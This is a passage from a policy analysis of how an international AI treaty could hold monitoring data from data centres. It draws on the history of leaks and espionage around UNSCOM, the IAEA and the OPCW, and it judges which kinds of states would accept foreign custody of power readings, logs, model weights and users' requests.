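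The alleged antennas raise a different danger, that a device installed to monitor a building can also eavesdrop on it. The splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, which shows the operator what leaves by cable, would not reveal a hidden radio. A host could check for one by having the verifier bring several identical devices and dismantling one, chosen at random, before the others are installed.

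Iraq was an extreme case. The Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated state, and the country accused of abusing them was trying to overthrow Iraq's government. UNMOVIC warns that many of the lessons from Iraq may not apply elsewhere. Even so, the scandal harmed verification as well as Iraq. It discredited UNSCOM, which the Security Council replaced with UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNSCOM's inspectors had left before the 1998 air strikes, and UNMOVIC's did not begin work until November 2002. In the meantime, Iraq worked on banned missiles.

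### Iran's charge against the nuclear agency

On 10 June 2025 the Iranian news agency Fars quoted an unnamed Iranian intelligence source as saying the IAEA had been secretly passing Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* adds that the agency had allegedly given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. The source said Iran had discovered this in a secret archive of Israeli documents that its Intelligence Ministry had obtained.

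Iranian outlets published some of the documents two days later. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025), the outlets accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of working with Israeli officials since 2016 to shape its reports on Iran. The documents allegedly included records of meetings with Israel's former representative to the agency and a request for an "immediate meeting" on 10 May 2016.

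This is weak evidence of a leak. Diplomats in Vienna meet routinely, and Grossi did not take over the agency until late 2019. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found nothing concrete in the first batch, although an Israeli newspaper is not a neutral source. Israel could also have got the scientists' names from Iran's nuclear archive, which its foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, seized in 2018.

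Some of the Israeli documents may still be genuine. According to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*, Grossi said that the information Iran claimed to have "seems to refer" to Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the agency monitors. But even if Iran did steal real documents from Israel, they may not prove that the agency leaked anything.

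The agency made the opposite accusation. In a confidential report to member states on 31 May, it said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly sensitive agency documents some years earlier. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reported that Grossi repeated this publicly on 9 June and called Iran's conduct incompatible with the spirit of cooperation. The agency's accusation does not rebut Iran's, which came the next day, but it is better sourced. It appeared in a formal report that member states could question, whereas Iran's came from an anonymous official through a domestic news agency.

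If the agency is right, the state under inspection committed the theft. A host that can read its inspectors' papers learns what they suspect and which questions to prepare for. The verifier therefore has as much reason as the host to want a secure custodian.

Iran also had a grievance that did not depend on any leak. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Mossad gave the agency documents in 2018 and that Grossi, once in office, pressed Iran harder about the possible military work they described. In June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant, and Israel attacked the next day. Within a week Iran was calling the agency a "partner" in Israel's "war of aggression" (Free Malaysia Today, *Iran calls IAEA a 'partner' in Israel's 'war of aggression'*, 2025). The documented flow of secrets was from Israel to the agency, which is legitimate and often useful. But a host state questioned on the basis of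 a rival's intelligence is likely to assume that the rival will also see what it tells the agency.

### Russian officers in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, who had set up specialised equipment near the OPCW's offices. British intelligence and a second Dutch service helped. The officers were preparing to hack into the OPCW's networks, according to the Dutch statement in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). When the Netherlands made the case public that October, a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed the allegations as "big fantasies", DutchNews.nl (2018) reported.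 Her denial is hard to reconcile with the men's location and equipment.

Russia was a member of the organisation, so it already had a right to whatever the secretariat shared with members, but evidently that was not enough for it. An AI treaty's members would include the states with the best hackers, and giving them generous access to the data would not stop them from looking for more.

A competent security service in the country where the OPCW has its headquarters stopped the operation, and the organisation's legal immunities played no part. Governments choosing a seat for an AI custodian should therefore consider how well a country catches foreign spies and whether its law punishes them. Austrian law still does not punish spying on an international organisation. However, a service good enough to protect the custodian's building could probably also spy on it, so a host state would want the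 seat to be in a country it does not regard as a rival.

### How many leaks are on record

Nobody appears to have published a count of confirmed leaks of safeguards data. The clearest case is the loss of documents to Iran, which the agency itself reported. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) discusses a graph that someone leaked to the Associated Press. Outsiders had supplied the graph to the agency, and a government that supplies such material can leak it as easily as the agency's staff can. The public record therefore shows at least one confirmed loss from the agency, one leak of uncertain origin and a larger number of accusations.

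This list of known leaks is short for an agency that has kept files on dozens of countries for decades, but its shortness is better evidence that leaks seldom become public than that they seldom happen. A skilled spy leaves no trace of a theft, and a custodian that discovers one has reason to keep quiet about it. The agency did not tell its members that Iran had acquired its documents until years after it happened.

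### Evidence that states trust confidential organisations

We can also look at whether governments act as though their secrets are safe. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) examines when states give intelligence to the IAEA. A government that knows another state is cheating would like to expose it, but the evidence may reveal a satellite's capabilities or an informant's identity. The target would then adapt, for example by moving its work underground. An organisation that keeps the evidence confidential can reduce this risk by checking it and publishing only the conclusion.

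The argument does not require perfect secrecy. Put simply, if B is the benefit of exposing the cheat, C the cost if the secret gets out and q the chance that it does, a state should share when:

B > q × C

If B is 10 and C is 50, the state should share as long as the chance of a leak is below 20%.

Carnegie and Carson tested the idea with new data on intelligence given to the agency and an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The result is encouraging, but it is hard to credit to confidentiality alone because the agency was also changing in other ways, including relying more on outside information after the 1991 discovery that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from it.

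*Secrets in Global Governance*, by Carnegie and Carson, extended the research to war crimes, trade and foreign investment, using interviews and archives as well as statistics. By their count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for keeping sensitive information confidential. The United States, for example, resisted giving intelligence to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia until the tribunal adopted rules to protect it. The intelligence it then supplied helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević.

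In a draft chapter of the book, Carnegie and Carson wrote that the organisations they studied rarely leaked sensitive information. The officials they interviewed credited a culture of discretion, small bureaucracies and the habit of telling only a few named people. These officials had some interest in praising their own systems, but one admitted that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's computers. The states used the system anyway, the official said, because it kept everyone else out.

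This should give a host state only limited comfort. The governments in the nuclear study volunteered secrets about other countries and could stop whenever they liked. A state hosting monitoring under an AI treaty would have to hand over its own secrets, and the data might prove that it had broken the treaty. It would also worry most about the few countries that the officials expected to break in.

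Trade disputes are a closer comparison, since they often involve a state's own companies, and the draft chapter's examples are less reassuring. In 1998 Canada held back much of the information that could have helped it answer a Brazilian complaint about aircraft subsidies. South Korea later refused to disclose its shipbuilders' costs in a dispute with the European Union. The other governments could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding a breach. An AI host that withheld its logs would leave its rivals with the same doubt.

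### Matching the safeguard to the failure

| Failure | Example | Main safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | GRU officers near the OPCW | Compartments, so that one break-in yields little | Skilled states may still get into some of them |
| Disloyal staff | UNSCOM inspectors working for intelligence services | Staffing rules, backed by access logs the host can see | What people remember |
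| Lawful disclosure to members | UNSCOM recordings sent abroad for decoding | Compartments written into the treaty | Members may demand more once they suspect a breach |
| Use beyond the treaty's purpose | Intercepts that Washington kept | Collecting less | Weaker evidence of compliance |

UNMOVIC first changed the staffing rules, hiring its inspectors on UN contracts so that their own governments no longer paid them. The Mail & Guardian reported that Blix's team of 270 came from 44 countries and included 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. Blix promised to dismiss anyone caught spying. These rules removed an obvious conflict of interest, but they also ended an arrangement in which governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best experts for free. Engineers who understand large training runs are also concentrated in a few companies and countries, so an AI custodian would have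 trouble finding enough of them elsewhere.

The new contracts did not end the leaks. An American official showed Blix photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb that Blix believed could only have come from inside the UN weapons office. MacAskill reports in *Blix I was a target too* that Blix could not tell whether a staff member had handed them over or the Americans had broken into the secure fax.

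UNMOVIC admitted in its own review that documents were "lost, misplaced or stolen", and a custodian that cannot say which of these happened cannot reassure a host state. An access log, which records who opened each file and when, would have narrowed the possibilities, but UNMOVIC had nothing comparable.

Hosts would want to see the log, but a live view would reveal which records the inspectors found suspicious. The custodian could instead add a random number to each entry to prevent guessing, send the host a hash of the result immediately, and disclose the entry itself once the inquiry was over. A log still would not detect an analyst who photographed a screen, or an intruder who had taken control of the logging system.

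Compartments limit how much any one person or break-in can expose. The Washington Institute reported that intelligence supplied to UNMOVIC went first to only two people, the chairman and the officer in charge of intelligence. If each person with access has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with two people and about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) with 100.

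Limiting access to a few people also carries a risk. At UNSCOM, only Butler and his deputy could see the American transcripts, so the rest of the organisation could not judge what the operation had become. The group allowed to see an AI host's records should therefore include at least one person whom the host has accepted and who reports to someone outside the group.

Compartments keep out skilled outsiders only if they are separate in practice, for example on computers with no connection to one another or to the internet. Encryption is also only as trustworthy as its supplier. UNMOVIC used a system provided with a member state's help and accepted that some countries could probably break it, because its priority was to stop Iraq from reading its messages. An AI custodian could not make that choice, because the states best able to break its encryption would be the ones its hosts most feared.

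Even a perfectly secure agency may lawfully show a suspected host's secrets to other governments, as the IAEA can to its Board, so the treaty's drafters have to decide what disclosure to allow. Blix wanted a stricter rule for intelligence, under which governments gave tips to the inspectors but got nothing back ("the traffic is one way"). He admitted that in practice the inspectors probably told their sources whether a tip had proved correct.

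The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, opposed a strict one-way rule. Inspectors who found a suspicious machine routinely asked the supplier's government about it, and governments used inspectors' findings to prosecute illegal exporters. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) also considers the exchange of intelligence critical to verification, despite the risks to both sides. A narrow exception would meet most of these needs. Inspectors who found an undeclared AI chip could give its serial number to the country that made it and ask who had bought it, without revealing what the chip had been running.

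Misuse by a member that received the data lawfully is the hardest failure to prevent, because the custodian cannot control what that member does with it. The written guarantees that Russia wanted for Open Skies images would also have depended on the recipient's honesty. Collecting less data is the only measure that avoids this problem. UNSCOM could not listen to the units hiding weapons without also hearing Saddam's guards. A treaty can avoid creating such mixed records, for example by having a meter report only whether a group of chips exceeded its limit, without recording when the chips were used or for whom.

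## Which states would accept foreign custody of data from their data centres

Governments have accepted the risk of leaks and misuse when they got enough in return. What counts as enough would depend on the host. The United States and China build most of the leading AI models, and each would want to watch the other. A Gulf state may host very large data centres that are owned or mainly used by foreign companies. Many other countries have few AI chips and want more.

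### What bought acceptance before

Members of the Open Skies Treaty let rivals photograph their territory in exchange for the right to do the same. Russia left once it could no longer fly over the United States. A reciprocal arrangement like this suits states that can use each other's data. A country with no AI industry would gain little from the right to see power meter readings from Chinese data centres.

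The test-ban treaty's organisation also pays to set up monitoring stations and to run most of them. In return for its recordings, a host gets modern instruments, training and everyone else's data. An AI treaty could pay for power meters and network gateways in the same way, but hosts would have less reason to want them. A country can also use a seismometer to study its earthquakes, whereas a gateway that hashes traffic is of little use to the host except to prove that it complied.

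The nuclear agency could offer something more valuable, namely peaceful nuclear technology. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he wanted it both to spread that technology and to check that nobody misused it. Rockwood explains that a country can get nuclear material, equipment or whole facilities through the agency's assistance projects. If a project supplies nuclear material or a facility, the agreement generally requires safeguards, including inspections, and the agency can suspend its help if the country breaks the rules.

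Exemptions made custody acceptable to governments with military secrets. Non-nuclear-weapon states can temporarily remove submarine fuel from safeguards, and the United States obtained a much broader exemption.

### The American offer to the nuclear agency

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States to accept safeguards, and in 1967 this nearly prevented agreement on the treaty. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, an account by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem.

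President Johnson broke the deadlock on 2 December 1967 by offering to let the agency apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of both offers, and key industrial countries then accepted the treaty.

The resulting agreement took effect in December 1980, after the US Senate approved it unanimously. The United States alone decides which facilities are eligible, and the agency alone chooses which of those to inspect. The United States may take a facility off the list if it becomes important to national security, and may move nuclear material from a listed plant to an unlisted one. In the plants the agency selects, inspectors follow the same procedures as in non-nuclear-weapon states. Like those states, the United States is promised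 confidentiality and has the right to keep sensitive designs on its own premises.

The IAEA has inspected few American nuclear plants. The United States and Britain were together expected to have as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting every one would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only for plants that had advanced designs or were sensitive in international competition. The agency began inspecting American plants in 1981 with two power reactors and one fuel factory, and until 1988 it switched to different plants about every two years. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2020) reports that more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities had been eligible at some time. The agency had inspected 12 of them, or about 5%, and four were sending it accounting data.

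Some of the access was still sensitive. From 1983 to 1985 inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of a uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. In 1993 President Clinton offered to place material the American military no longer needed under safeguards, and the agency's checks later covered highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford. In 2009 the United States accepted a second agreement, an additional protocol. The NRC notes that this agreement also has a national security exclusion.

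The American offer is good evidence that a great power will let a foreign custodian hold its companies' secrets if this persuades others to join a treaty, but much weaker evidence that it will hand over data that could incriminate it. The United States is legally allowed to have nuclear weapons, and the agreement does not limit what it does with its nuclear material. The inspectors could therefore learn a lot about an American fuel factory, but they were very unlikely to catch the United States breaking a promise.

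For the same reason, the exclusion would not transfer easily to an AI treaty. Nobody needed to know what happened in the excluded American plants, because the treaty allowed the United States to make bombs there. If an AI treaty banned large training runs for everyone, rivals would worry most about the excluded sites. Suppose a state has a million top-end chips and excludes 1% of them. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the ban starts at about 32 chip-years of work, so the excluded chips could reach it in:

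32 × 8,760 hours ÷ 10,000 chips ≈ 28 hours

To make a banned training run take at least a year, the treaty would have to limit all the excluded sites together to 32 chips. If the limit on training were a hundred times higher, the sites could have 3,200. No large army would accept a limit of 32 chips, and large armies might not accept 3,200 either. Rivals would therefore need at least some evidence from military sites, such as power readings or proof that the chips lacked the fast links that training needs.

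The history of the offer also suggests that countries with their own AI companies, such as France, Japan and South Korea, might insist on equal treatment. Japan and West Germany were able to delay the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would have been much less useful without them. Countries with AI companies could object in the same way if foreigners could read their logs but not American or Chinese ones.

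### The United States and China

President Trump has publicly opposed anything like an international AI regulator. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle "SI" (super intelligence, his administration's name for AI), according to the White House pool report quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

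It is uncertain whether Trump said he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish agency Anadolu, uses "globalist", and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also presents the remark as a rejection of global rules. "Robust" would make it an objection to strict rules of any kind and "globalist" an objection to international ones, but a treaty secretariat with a right to American logs would fall under either description. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been clearer at the UN Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

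China is friendlier to international organisations but equally protective of its data. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported a UN institution for AI and called for respect for national sovereignty. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. Its support for such bodies is consistent with its position on sovereignty, because an organisation that shares technology and discusses standards does not need Chinese logs. China also said, in a 2020 initiative on data security, that states should not obtain data located in another country without that country's permission. That principle would allow a treaty archive to hold only the records that Beijing had agreed to send.

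At the Shenzhen meeting, President Xi Jinping urged Asia-Pacific economies to improve the flow of data across borders. According to IANS, his speech was about the digital economy and the use of AI to upgrade industry. He was asking for easier commerce, which a government can want without wanting foreigners to check its data centres.

Trump and Xi's talks in Washington in September 2026 produced little that would help a custodian. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed plans to hold an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It listed nothing on inspections, monitoring or the exchange of records. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although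 analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

The governments described these modest results differently. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list does not mention this agreement and uses the term "AI".

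More importantly, only the American account of the November meeting includes an agreement about military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

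Even a firm agreement of this kind would create little demand for monitoring data. A log can show that a model ran but can hardly show whether an officer thought about the model's advice before ordering an attack. Bessent said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding.

That competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. China may now buy no Nvidia chip more advanced than the second-tier H200, and Bessent said it had ordered few of those because it was trying to build its own. Each government therefore treats information about its computing power as an advantage over the other, and a treaty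 would require both to give up some of that advantage.

Both countries also have laws that could block transfers of monitoring data unless a treaty provided for them. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty secretariat may be neither, but a Chinese company would be unwise to assume so without asking the authorities. An American rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of bulk sensitive personal data, such as the health records of more than 10,000 people, to China, Russia and several other countries. Users' requests could easily include such records. But Article 36 also requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests in line with the treaties China has joined, and the American rule exempts transfers that an international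 agreement requires or authorises. If the two governments wanted to share monitoring data, the drafting needed to deal with these laws would delay them by a few months.

Current statements are a poor guide to what either government would do after a serious AI accident, or if it came to fear the other's next model more than inspection. Johnson made his offer after failed negotiations had shown that industrial countries might otherwise refuse to sign. Both countries already let the test-ban organisation archive their seismic data, although neither has ratified the treaty. They would probably begin an AI treaty with records of that kind, which reveal little and which the other side can partly check for itself. They would also insist that both sides send their records at the same time. A host could use the new incident channel to report at once that an instrument had failed.

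For more sensitive records, each government would probably trust its own inspectors more than an international secretariat. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives Washington and Beijing everything its technical body receives. This would suit both governments when the data came from other countries, but much less when it came from their own data centres, because each would be sending its records straight to its main rival. They are therefore more likely to agree to read sensitive files on each other's territory than to let either side take copies home.

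### States that host foreign-owned data centres

A Gulf government may have fewer secrets in its data centres than the foreigners who use them. If an American company trains a model in Abu Dhabi for a European customer, the logs contain information about the company's methods and the customer's business. The United Arab Emirates controls the site, but most of the sensitive information is American or European, so Emirati consent to foreign custody would not be enough if either of the other two governments objected.

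The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have already accepted a form of foreign oversight in return for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, the Emirati G42 and the Saudi Humain. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Their reports go to a single foreign government, which can stop future deliveries if the reports do not satisfy it.

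Washington will probably ask such hosts for more information. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) says that the November restrictions aim to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers. Enforcing such limits requires knowing who rents the chips. A host that wants American chips may therefore have to keep, and perhaps hand over, much the same customer records that an AI treaty would use.

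In practice, a Gulf government may be choosing between foreign custodians. An international agency with strict confidentiality rules would be less able than Washington to use the data for commercial advantage, and it would apply the same terms to neighbouring states. But a host with both American and Chinese customers might not want any single body to see its full customer list. The host also could not simply replace American oversight with the agency's, because the United States would still control the supply of chips. Unless the agency satisfied Washington, the host would have to report to both.

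Some states have gone further and given up jurisdiction over data stored on their territory. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, so that its government could keep working if an attack destroyed the originals. Luxembourg's officials may not seize anything in the Estonian part of the building or enter it without permission. People call this a data embassy because the protection resembles that of a diplomatic mission.

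Saudi Arabia has considered offering similar terms on a commercial scale. The draft Global AI Hub Law that its communications regulator published in April 2025 describes three arrangements. A foreign government could use a data centre for its own purposes under its own law. A company could run one under a foreign country's law, if that country had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A Saudi provider could also store customers' data under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi authorities had approved, and that country's courts could issue orders about the data.

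These examples show that a government will let foreign law apply inside a building on its territory if it values the business or the friendship enough. A treaty could protect a sealed store of monitoring data, or a facility for checking them, in the same way. This would remove much of the host's worry about sending data abroad and the verifier's about keeping them in the host state.

Luxembourg gave up power over Estonian data that it had no wish to read, whereas monitoring data would describe activity in the host's own data centres and might show that the host had broken the treaty. The Saudi hubs fall somewhere in between. Saudi Arabia would lose little by letting a custodian control the logs of a centre running American work, but rather more if the centre also served Saudi ministries.

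The European Union both hosts many American-owned data centres and demands information from foreign AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models sold in the Union, wherever their developers are based. The Commission can request documents and evaluate a model itself, through an online interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must protect trade secrets and delete collected data it no longer needs.

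Companies accept these powers because they want European customers. Their home governments do not have to consent, so market access is a quicker way to obtain information than a treaty, though it covers less. The Commission can examine a model that a company sells in Europe, but it cannot require a data centre in Texas or Guizhou to report every job it runs. A company with a secret model it never meant to sell would have no reason to cooperate.

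European governments would probably accept an international custodian more readily than most. They have reported their civil nuclear material to European Commission inspectors under the Euratom Treaty for decades, so they are used to another body holding sensitive industrial records. Their main difficulty would be personal data, because European privacy law restricts its transfer to international organisations as well as to foreign countries. A treaty that involved exporting users' requests would need a firm legal basis and strong safeguards.

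### States that want more computing power

Countries with few chips have less to reveal and more to gain. The best-known proposal for them follows the nuclear bargain of access in exchange for safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would promote access to AI and monitor compliance with safeguards. Under a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's rules for AI development. The parties would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, and later add random audits and on-chip security features.

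The leverage could be considerable, since Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Scher and colleagues would also reward members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and consider sanctions against states that stayed out.

The records need not be intrusive. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use but nothing about the work. A country that used its chips to run hospital software or translate textbooks could accept this without much risk.

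Many of these governments have asked for computing power and a say in how the world governs AI. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali called for a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. That August the UN General Assembly, where developing countries have a large majority, set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance, neither of which can inspect a data centre. But nearly all these countries already let the IAEA keep confidential files on their nuclear material, so international custody would not be new to them.

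States that accept foreign custody to get chips might still resent the terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires the other members to accept inspections, and an AI treaty under which the two leading powers monitored the rest would repeat that inequality. Governments that signed only to get chips would have little loyalty to the system. The supplier would also have less leverage after delivery until the chips needed replacing, because chips already in use are hard to take back.

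Competition among suppliers is a bigger problem for the bargain. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, including chips. A country that can buy from the United States on American terms does not need to satisfy an international agency. Bessent believes Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but a buyer that wanted to avoid monitoring might settle for a slower Chinese chip. Belfield's plan therefore depends on the United States and China imposing the same condition, and countries without chips will probably accept custody only after those two have agreed on it.

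A country that rents its computing power also has an interest in protecting its citizens' data, and offers of chips would not resolve that concern. If Kenya's health ministry uses a model hosted in Virginia or Abu Dhabi, Kenya has no logs of its own to export, but its citizens' questions may be stored in another party's treaty archive. Such countries would have good reason to support strict limits on what a custodian may collect, and to ask that customers' governments, as well as the host, have a say in whether the data is passed on.

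### Likely acceptance, by record and custodian

No government has yet faced these choices in a treaty, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on earlier treaties and current policies. They assume that the United States and China have already agreed to limit AI training and that the same reporting rules apply to both. "Likely" means that most governments in the group would accept the arrangement on terms similar to those of existing treaties. "Conditional" means that they would probably demand the term stated, and "unlikely" means that they would refuse even if other states accepted.

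| Record and custodian | United States and China | Hosts of foreign-owned centres | States seeking computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings, in an archive open to all members | Likely: rivals can already estimate them | Likely: they reveal little about customers | Likely: the treaty could pay for the meters |
| Chip counts and general locations, with a confidential agency abroad | Conditional: separate rules for military sites | Likely: they already report to get chips | Likely: a small price for imports |
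| Hashes of network traffic, copied to all members | Conditional: both send them at the same time | Likely: the contents stay at home | Likely: if the treaty pays for the equipment |
| Camera images, with a confidential agency abroad | Conditional: no views inside military sites | Conditional: the centre's owner agrees | Likely: they have few designs to protect |
| Workload logs, with a confidential agency abroad | Unlikely: they could expose military work | Conditional: the owners' and main customers' governments agree | Conditional: the supply of chips depends on it |
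| Workload logs, in the host state under the host's and custodian's seals | Conditional: equal access and rules for wartime | Likely: similar to a data embassy | Likely: no copy leaves the country |
| Training code and model weights, with an agency abroad | Unlikely: one leak could give away a lead | Unlikely: the owners' governments would object | Conditional: only for models of little commercial value |
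| Training code and model weights, read on the host's premises | Conditional: inspectors take no copies | Conditional: the owner's government agrees | Likely: similar to the rule for nuclear designs |
| All users' requests, with an agency abroad | Unlikely: they may contain state secrets | Unlikely: customers would leave | Unlikely: they expose citizens and ministries |
| A small random sample of users' requests, in the host state, with one key held abroad | Conditional: no classified work in the sample | Conditional: customers' governments accept the rules | Conditional: strict limits on who may read it |
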